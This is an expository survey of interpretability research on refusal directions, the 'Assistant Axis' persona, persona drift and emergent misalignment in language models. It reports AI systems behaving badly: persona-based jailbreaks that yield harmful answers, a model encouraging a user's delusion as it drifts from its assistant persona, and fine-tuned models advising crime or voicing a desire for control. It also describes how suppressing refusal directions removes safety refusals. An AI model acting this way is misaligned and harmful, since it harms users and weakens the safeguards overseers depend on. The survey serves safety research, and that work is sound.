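In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that reason about safety first, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with safety reasoning.

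They also measured the distance between harmful and harmless requests at each layer, relative to the typical size of an activation. In Llama and Qwen models trained with ordinary SFT or ORPO, this distance peaked in the later middle layers and then declined. In those trained on reasoning, it rose gradually through the network with no sharp peak. Refusal was therefore less concentrated in particular layers after reasoning training, but it did not necessarily use more directions within a layer.

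The two SFT runs are the cleaner comparison because they used the same requests, whereas ORPO used a different data mix with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the change in first words caused the difference, and learning to produce whole chains of reasoning could change the activations for many other reasons.

### Secondary directions from safety training

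Since 2025, several studies have found more than one direction involved in refusal. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured how activations shift during safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests disguised with fictional scenarios, role-play and other devices, using SFT in one run and DPO in another. For each layer they then fitted the linear rule that best turns an activation before training into the one after it,

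$$h_{\text{after}} \approx M h_{\text{before}} + b,$$

and counted how many singular values of $M - I$ hold a set share of the sum of squares. Here $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

With SFT, one direction was enough in the first ten layers. The number of directions needed peaked around layer 20 of 32 and returned to one at the last layer. With DPO, it was still rising at the last layer. This number excludes $b$, the part of the shift that is the same for every request, so the extra directions describe how the shift varies from one request to another.

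The largest direction responded mainly to harmful subject matter, and in later layers it predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to how a request was disguised. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and tended to weaken the main direction in later layers, while another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and tended to strengthen it. One smaller direction mostly affected refusals of a single family of disguised requests. Much of the smaller directions' effect comes through the main one. Pan and colleagues expect more varied training data to produce more of these smaller directions. Their data combined several kinds of disguise, so plainer refusal training might produce fewer.

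### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked how many different directions can control refusal in a finished model. They searched for directions by their effect on behavior, rather than by averaging activations. They looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of all mixtures of several perpendicular directions with no negative weights.

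They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the least effective directions in the cone became weaker. This happened at fewer dimensions in small Qwen models than in large ones, perhaps because small models' activations have fewer entries (1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight model, compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion-weight model).

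A model's refusal directions can form a cone with several dimensions even if refusal depends on a single number. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first two entries of an activation add up to more than 10. Adding (1, 0) to those entries brings the model closer to refusing, as does adding (0, 1) or any positive mixture of the two. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, but refusal depends only on the sum. The cone's dimension counts the independent directions that influence refusal. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found many steering vectors that all improved reasoning.

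Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that work separately. Perpendicular directions can still interact, because a change along one can alter the other after passing through the network's nonlinear layers. They called two directions independent if suppressing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, although each new one had less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects also added up when the researchers combined the directions.

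This is stronger evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, but it doesn't rule out a shared final decision. In the example with the sum, the two entries could be independent and still have effects that add up. The search also trained every direction on the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues had produced with the original refusal direction. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

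### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that ask for something they can't do, or that only look harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models. In Gemma 2 9B, typical cosines between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

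Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed in the form of refusal they produced, such as a statement of policy, a request for missing information or a softer deflection. Joad and colleagues conclude that linear steering acts as a single control knob on a more complicated system. The comparison is less informative at high strengths, where the models refuse almost everything whichever direction the researchers use. The conclusion also seems to fit safety refusals better than other kinds. Suppressing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of other kinds of requests, such as incomplete and unsupported ones. The test set was built so that this rate was 50% without any intervention.

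*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that explaining 80% of the variance took substantially more principal components for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. This could mean that over-refusal has many separate causes, or only that the harmless requests were more varied.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to induce and suppress refusal. They tried sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough and more added little. Different methods of finding that direction worked about equally well. They then instructed the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Five directions were not enough to control these refusals reliably, and the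 directions for refusals of harmful requests had little effect on them.

The two tests found their directions differently, so the results don't establish that instructed refusal has more than five dimensions. For safety refusals, Wang and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless requests, before the model answered. For instructed refusals, they compared activations at the end of complete answers, when the refusal was already written. Those directions may represent having refused more than deciding to refuse, in which case adding more of them would not help.

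The result also suggests that the first-word account is incomplete. Instructed refusals can begin with the same stock phrases as safety refusals, such as "I cannot assist". If the safety direction only made such openings likely, suppressing it should have affected both kinds of refusal. In the middle layers, the direction probably represents something closer to the reason for refusing, which training has linked to the stock opening.

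### The circuits that refusal steering uses

Different directions can have the same effect if later layers process them the same way. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of steering toward or away from refusal through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They treated each model as a network of components and estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the model's next words. About 8% to 11% of the connections after the steered layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect.

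One study compared three steering vectors in Gemma and Llama: a difference of means, one trained to predict example answers, and one trained on preference pairs. Their cosine similarities with one another were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits they acted through overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The circuit found with one vector accounted for most of the effect of the others, while random sets of connections twice as large accounted for less than 10%.

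Much of the steering vectors' effect passes through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Attention scores determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and attention values determine what information it takes from them. When Cheng and colleagues kept all the scores as they were without steering, the vectors lost only about 9% of their effect on average, compared with 64% when the values were kept unchanged. Refusal steering thus mainly changes what information moves between tokens and has little effect on which tokens it comes from.

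The steering vectors were also sparse. Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% to 96% of the vectors' entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. The remaining entries overlapped between methods more than they would by chance. Sparsity is separate from dimension, since a steering vector is one direction whether it has ten nonzero entries or thousands.

The shared circuits help explain why researchers keep finding new refusal directions that have much the same effect. Cheng and colleagues did not show that every refusal direction uses these circuits. They added all three vectors at the same layer and did not test directions chosen to be independent, which may use different ones.

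## The assistant persona as a position on one main axis

The assistant persona is a manner of speaking that includes refusing, explaining, offering help and identifying as an AI, so it would be more surprising for one direction to capture it than to capture refusal alone. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three models play hundreds of characters and found that the largest difference among the characters was roughly how much each resembled the default assistant.

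### Vectors for 275 roles

The researchers studied the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each of a role's prompts with each question gave 1,200 answers per role.

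A judge model sorted the answers into three groups, according to whether the model being studied fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the first group, and separately over those in the second, dropping any group with fewer than ten answers. Many roles therefore have two vectors. The default assistant's vector came from answers to the same questions, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

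The researchers then took the principal components of the role vectors. They repeated the whole procedure with 240 character traits, such as calm, flippant and dramatic.

| Model | Role vectors | Components for 70% of variance among roles | Components for 70% of variance among traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The first component has roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The roles fall in nearly the same order in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant lies 3% of the range from the evaluator end. On each of the next nine components, it lies at least 27% of the range from either end.

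The later components differ more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

### Steering toward and away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a difference of means,

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

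where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the default assistant's average activation and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the vectors of the fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in all three models. At a cosine of 0.71, about half of the axis's squared length lies along that component and the other half lies elsewhere.

The researchers recommend the difference of means because the first component doesn't always measure similarity to the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of the three main models, the default assistant was not at either end of that component.

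To test whether the axis affects behavior, they steered the models while asking them questions such as "What is your name?" under prompts for 50 assistant-like roles. The models normally play these roles while still identifying as AI. Under an economist prompt, Qwen normally said that an Alibaba lab had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With this steering, Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, and Gemma invented mostly nonhuman ones. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis seems to control how far a model moves from the assistant persona, while the prompt and the model determine which character replaces it.

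The second test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Each gave the model a persona likely to comply and then asked a harmful question. Between 65% and 89% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a persona. Steering toward the assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly in some models, and more often the model gave a harmless answer on the topic.

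### Holding activations in the assistant's range

Steering shifts every activation, including those that were already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Despite its name, the cap works here as a floor.

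The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections from 912,000 answers, most of which the models gave under role or trait prompts. The researchers report that the default assistant's average lies near this value, so the cap probably alters some ordinary answers. The cap had to be applied to several layers at once, eight in Qwen and sixteen in Llama, each with its own axis.

Harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, while scores on instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the result may slightly overstate how well the method works.

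About 40% of the harmful answers remained even though the cap kept projections above the threshold. Harmfulness therefore depends on more than the position on this axis. An experiment with two-turn conversations supports this conclusion. The first turn gave Qwen a role, and the second asked a harmful question. The position on the axis after the first turn correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

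### Persona drift

A model can also leave the assistant's range without a role prompt, which the researchers call persona drift. They had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. Coding and writing conversations mostly kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them well away from it.

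In one test conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening, and Qwen began to encourage the delusion as its projection onto the axis fell. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously.

To find the cause of these shifts, Lu and colleagues turned each of 15,000 user messages into an embedding, a vector that summarizes its meaning. A linear regression on the embeddings predicted the position of the model's next answer with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous answer with an $R^2$ of only 0.10. They infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

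The regression is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A message's embedding contains information about its topic, and average position differs by topic, so knowing only that a message came from a therapy conversation would allow a fair prediction of position. The $R^2$ for changes may be low because successive messages in a conversation tend to be alike, so their positions are too, and the small changes between them may be mostly noise. Sending the same message after different histories would separate the effect of the message from that of the history.

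One case study does fit the researchers' account. When a prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information, its projection onto the axis fell. Ordinary requests for explanations brought the projection back to the assistant's range, and Qwen then refused to answer a question about a fake passport in half of its attempts.

But earlier answers matter too. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) showed this in *Where is the Mind?* with a small experiment on Qwen. They took a conversation in which the model had come to speak as a conscious being and, without changing the text, shifted the stored attention keys and values for the model's own earlier answers toward the assistant persona. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts before the edit and a language model in all ten afterwards. The experiment used a single conversation, but the intervention is more direct than a regression.

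In their other experiment, Qwen's position on the axis while it processed the user's messages hardly depended on whether the researchers had capped its own answers. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis describes the user during those tokens. If so, a low reading there would not show that the assistant has drifted, which complicates using the axis as a monitor.

Coding may not stay safe in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured behavioral drift in 23 models during long sessions as coding agents, including one with 9,643 steps. The amount of drift varied between models. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's manner. The drift is compatible with the stability that Lu and colleagues found in coding conversations, which lasted at most 15 turns.

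### How low-dimensional persona space is

The 4 to 19 components describe differences between each role's average answers. If a model plays the ghost as mournful in one answer and playful in the next, averaging removes that difference before the analysis begins. Describing individual answers would almost certainly take more components.

The choice of data may also favor an assistant-like first component. At least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen have two vectors, one from fully played answers and one from answers in which the model still identified as an AI, so the data contain the contrast between assistant and character many times. This can't fully explain the component, which also separates consultants from ghosts, but analyzing only the fully played roles would be a cleaner test.

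The researchers and Claude also chose the roles, and a list with more professions and fewer mythical beings might produce a different main component. The axis itself seems less sensitive to the choice of roles. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the axis for Qwen in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, and its cosine similarity with the original was 0.964. But their roles came from the same list, so the check is little evidence about characters outside it.

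Lu and colleagues also measured how much the persona components matter in ordinary use. Across 18,777 answers from real chats, the components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Random directions would explain less than 10% on average, even if there were as many of them as role vectors. Persona thus accounts for a substantial part of the variation in a chat, but most of the variation has other sources, probably content and syntax.

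Counting principal components can also overstate the number of dimensions when the vectors lie on a curve. The points on a circle need two components, although a single number, the angle, locates each of them. A straight line between two of these points also leaves the circle, so a straight axis would follow a curve accurately only over short distances. *PersonaManifold* (2026) treats personas as points on a curved surface. It estimates the surface from about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters, and steers along it instead of adding a fixed vector.

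Further training can change the count as well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. Ten components with equal variance give 10, and one dominant component gives a value near 1. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a Qwen3 model spread its personas over fewer directions, especially near the output.

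### A different axis in each language

Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate axis from Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using machine translations of the prompts and questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Similarity was generally lower for languages that make up less of the web.

Noise explains little of this. Two separate extractions in Swahili had a cosine similarity of 0.886 with each other, and two in English had 0.969. Correcting for this noise would raise the similarity between Swahili and English only from 0.378 to about 0.41. Differences in role-playing may explain more. The model fully played its role in only 38% of answers in the rarest languages, compared with 82% in the most common ones, although the trends held when all the answers were included.

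Even so, the axes had similar effects. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests with a prompt that told the model to play an unscrupulous character. The model gave clear and useful help with 51% of the requests. Strong steering toward the assistant reduced this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. Steering away along a language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering away along the English axis. Different refusal vectors also have similar effects.

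Capping depends more on the language because it uses an absolute threshold. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's average projection onto the English axis was below the English threshold. A cap using the English threshold would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages.

### What base models already represent

Lu and colleagues asked whether post-training creates persona space or inherits it. They ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the role-play answers that the tuned version had written and recomputed the components. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the tuned model, and the default assistant again lay at one end of the first component.

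The refusal direction differed much more between a base model and its tuned version, but the two results are not directly comparable. Researchers measured refusal at the end of the prompt, where a base model and an assistant are preparing different replies. In the persona comparison, both models read the same finished text, and any good model of text would represent the difference between a consultant's report and a ghost's lament. The comparison therefore shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not that it uses the same directions to produce them.

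Steering comes closer to testing this. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Completions about work such as therapy and consulting became more common, and those about a religious purpose became rarer. The models also described themselves more often as kind or helpful. They conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

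### Persona vectors during pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of borrowed text by having the base model write its own. They studied 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Base models don't follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had a trait, or its opposite, and let the model continue the text. The persona vector for that trait is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

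Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humor vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so about 9% of their squared length lay along the final direction. Yet adding them to the fully tuned model made its answers express the trait more strongly. Early vectors generally worked in Apertus 8B, a second open model, too, but evil vectors had almost no effect on its tuned version unless they came from late in pretraining.

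The vectors' effects also changed over the stages of post-training. SFT weakened only the effect of the impolite vector, perhaps because its example answers are polite. The effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened mainly during DPO, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed them little. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume".

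That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Steering with an old vector shows that the tuned model's later layers still respond to it. To show that post-training works by strengthening or weakening such directions, the researchers would have to compare them with the shift that post-training causes. The four traits are also different from the Assistant Axis, which nobody has traced through pretraining in the same way. There is good evidence that the components of personas form early, but it is less certain how much of the finished assistant consists of them.

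### Assistant features and narrative features

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine the separate parts of the difference between the assistant and other characters. These small networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The study compared three settings in Gemma 3 4B: the default assistant, four role-played personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and stories with characters. After filtering, 108 to 225 features remained at each of three layers, and the researchers interpreted them by strengthening and suppressing each one.

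A few features make the model act more like the assistant. Some make it describe itself as an AI, and others add habits such as offering help or comforting the user. Narrative features make the text more vivid and literary. Suppressing some of these narrative features also made the model sound like the assistant, as if it were describing a character instead of speaking as one. Two of the narrative features seem to belong to what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model speaks from inside a character.

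The activity of these features suggests that the assistant's traits do not weaken in step as immersion grows, which would mean that the settings differ along more than a single line.

| Setting | Features for assistant traits, average share of samples in which active | Clearest immersion feature, share of samples in which active |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 82% | 4% |
| Role-played personas | 57% | 86% |
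| Story characters | about 2% or less | 100% |

Immersion rises by 82 percentage points from the assistant to role-play, while the assistant's traits fall by 25. From role-play to stories, immersion rises by only 14 points and the traits nearly vanish. These are frequencies, not coordinates in activation space, but describing all three settings takes at least two numbers, because a role-playing model is immersed and still keeps much of the assistant.

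How much a persona resembles the assistant also depends on which features are compared. The English teacher was closest to the assistant in tone and subject matter, but the robot had the strongest features for the assistant's identity and traits.

The study therefore supports using the axis as a measuring scale, but not as a complete description of the persona. Danilov and colleagues computed a similar direction by taking the difference between mean assistant and mean role-play activations, though they say they do not consider it canonical or unique. Suppressing certain narrative features brings out the assistant. Strengthening these features moved activations toward the role-play end of the direction, and suppressing them moved activations back.

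Immersion may also help explain persona drift. In emotional conversations, the main immersion feature in Gemma became active immediately, even though no prompt had asked for role-play. In Llama 3.1 8B, a corresponding feature began at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. In neutral conversations, both features stayed nearly inactive for all ten turns.

The main experiments used a small model, four personas and mostly emotional messages, although the central results also held in Llama. Sparse autoencoders often split one underlying direction into several features, so the eight features that bring out the assistant persona could represent fewer than eight independent directions.

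## Traits that small adapters train into a model

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behavior can change its whole persona. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A very small update can cause it, so it has become the best-studied test of whether a change of persona can be low-dimensional.

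Betley and colleagues found the effect in 2025 after training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to express anti-human views and give violent or deceptive advice when asked unrelated questions. According to Beckmann and Butlin, models trained on secure code did none of this. Many later studies reuse Betley's eight open questions and scoring method. A judge model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

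### Nine adapters of rank 1

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen2.5 14B on bad medical advice. With a rank-32 adapter on each of 336 weight matrices (138 million trained parameters), 18.8% of the model's answers were misaligned. With only nine rank-1 adapters, each in a different layer (about 170,000 trained parameters), 11.25% were misaligned.

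Each of the nine adapters changes the output matrix of an MLP layer. Like any rank-1 change, it adds $b\,(a \cdot x)$ to the output for an input $x$, so it changes the output only along $b$. If $a \cdot x$ were the same for every token, the adapter would be an ordinary steering vector.

The researchers' direction for misalignment is the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector at a single middle layer made up to 50% of the original chat model's answers misaligned. They also removed the direction from fine-tuned models with

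$$h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1, so that the new activation has no component along $v$. Removing one such direction at every layer cut the nine-adapter model's rate from 11.25% to 1%. The same vector cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model that had 336 adapters and had learned from reckless advice about extreme sports. This transfer is the best evidence that different training runs rely on something in common.

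When Soligo and colleagues trained a single rank-1 adapter, its vector $b$ had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer, so 0.16% of its squared length lay along that direction. Removing this small component from $b$ still reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing the misalignment direction from the activations reduced misalignment by 76% when done at that layer alone and by 98% when done at all layers. The shifts that the two vectors caused later in the network were more similar than the vectors themselves, with a cosine similarity of 0.42. Refusal vectors with low cosine similarity to each other likewise work through largely the same circuits.

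The nine adapters have partly different effects. In an attempt to classify answers using only the nine values of $a \cdot x$, six of the values helped identify misaligned answers outside medicine, and two others helped identify medical ones. Strengthening the six adapters made 52% of answers misaligned, and none of the harmful answers concerned medicine. Strengthening the two medical adapters while reversing the six made 30% of answers medical, up from about 1%, and only 13% misaligned.

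A third test indicates that the general and medical components are not cleanly divided, because the two "medical" adapters also carry a good deal of general misalignment. Strengthening these two alone made 75% of answers misaligned, more than the six general adapters did, but only 7.7% of answers were bad medical advice.

A single steering vector reproduces emergent misalignment less well than the adapter it comes from. In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an adapter trained on insecure code at a single layer caused emergent misalignment for some choices of layer. Steering with the average activation shift from such an adapter required a multiplier of 20 to 150, and it made answers less coherent than the adapter did at a similar level of misalignment. The shift was computed on an unrelated task, where the adapter's effect may have been weak if its strength depends on the input. This would help explain the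 large multipliers.

### Why training finds the general solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could simply learn to give bad medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), a later paper from the same group, shows that this narrow solution exists and has its own direction in the activations. To reach it, the researchers had to add a penalty to the training loss:

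$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad advice}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero if they are identical. When the penalty applies to other subjects, any change there adds to the training loss, but the model can still learn to give bad medical advice. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

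The researchers then compared the two solutions. The general one achieved a lower loss, and perturbations damaged it less. Its direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. This fits the finding of Moskvoretskii and colleagues that persona directions form early in pretraining, since fine-tuning can then strengthen a direction that already has a large effect.

The formula for a rank-1 adapter suggests another reason. To make the model misbehave everywhere, the adapter needs a suitable $b$ and a value of $a \cdot x$ that is positive for most inputs. To make it misbehave only on medical questions, the adapter needs $a \cdot x$ to be positive for those questions and close to zero for everything else. The need to stay close to zero further restricts the choice of $a$, and a small change to $a$ can violate it.

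Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could produce a less harmful solution without an added penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest difference between such runs shrank as they sampled more answers, as it would if it came from noise. Changing the schedule was therefore not enough to reach a narrow solution in this setup, though all the runs used LoRA.

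The efficiency account does not fully explain when misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. If the general solution were simply the easiest way to learn the task, misalignment should appear as the model learns the task. Most of the task may be easy to learn with or without the general direction, which may help mainly with the last part of the loss.

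Surface features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out minor properties of the data without changing its meaning, models could repeatedly become misaligned and then realigned. Neither the similarity of the LoRA weights nor the size of the gradients reliably marked these transitions.

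### Persona vectors and training shifts

Chen and colleagues (2025) found trait directions without first training a misaligned model. They prompted a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They called the resulting directions persona vectors. The main traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused, and adding a vector strengthened its trait while subtracting it weakened the trait.

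Fine-tuning often moved a model along several trait vectors at once, so a shift along the evil vector could accompany a rise in sycophancy. To show that a vector specifically predicts its own trait, researchers have to test whether it predicts that trait better than the other vectors do.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to keep a model from acquiring a trait, by steering it toward that trait during training. Suppose fitting the data requires a total shift of 3 along the evil vector. If steering supplies all 3, the weights don't have to learn any of it, and the shift disappears when steering stops. If steering supplies −2, the weights have to learn a shift of 5, which remains afterwards.

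A result in Drake and Eberstadt (2026), *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fits this arithmetic. They steered a Qwen2.5 model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and its misalignment rate rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions did not raise the rate. They take this as a sign that the direction's role depends on the training data. But if the steering stopped when training ended, the rise may have come from the weights adjusting to offset the steering.

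### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-4o sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the changed directions. They ranked the features by how much their activation increased across nine misaligned models. Then they steered the original model along the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

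The strongest feature, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. The feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while misalignment appeared in the models' answers only once the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

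Models trained on different data differed in their mix of active features and in how they misbehaved. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful suggestions. Obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. Steering against the toxic persona feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but left some in the model trained on bad legal advice. The feature is therefore a good indicator of emergent misalignment but does not fully describe it.

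Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused emergent misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini. A reward carries far less information than a set of example answers, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The same reasoning makes very small adapters plausible for reinforcement learning on math.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the feature whose activity fell most. It is most active on instructional and explanatory web text with a tone like ChatGPT's. Strengthening it left misalignment and incoherence both below 1% in every misaligned model. Emergent misalignment thus seems to involve losing the assistant persona as well as gaining unpleasant ones. These could be a single change along one direction or two separate changes that happen together.

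### Subtracting weights

Researchers can also isolate a trait in the weights. They train one copy of a model to show the trait and another to show its opposite, then subtract:

$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_-.$$

Changes that both runs share, such as learning the format of the examples, partly cancel. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. In tests on sycophancy, steering with $w$ changed the content of answers more than activation steering did, particularly on questions unlike the training examples. The cosine similarity between a run's weight change and a vector for evil also identified most runs that had caused emergent misalignment, without the need to elicit a bad answer.

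One multiplier controls the trait, as with a scaled adapter, but $w$ can have a high rank. If both runs use rank-32 adapters, their difference can have rank up to 64 in each matrix. The advantage over activation steering may come from this extra freedom, since a weight change can have a different effect on each input.

### The same content in a different format

The transfer between medical and sports advice was a fairly easy test, because both datasets consist of people asking for advice and getting harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of some of the data but kept its content. For example, they turned a question about blood donation into a coding task whose answer contained the same bad advice. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across models and datasets.

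They then compared the misalignment directions from models trained on different data.

| Model | Data behind the two directions | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
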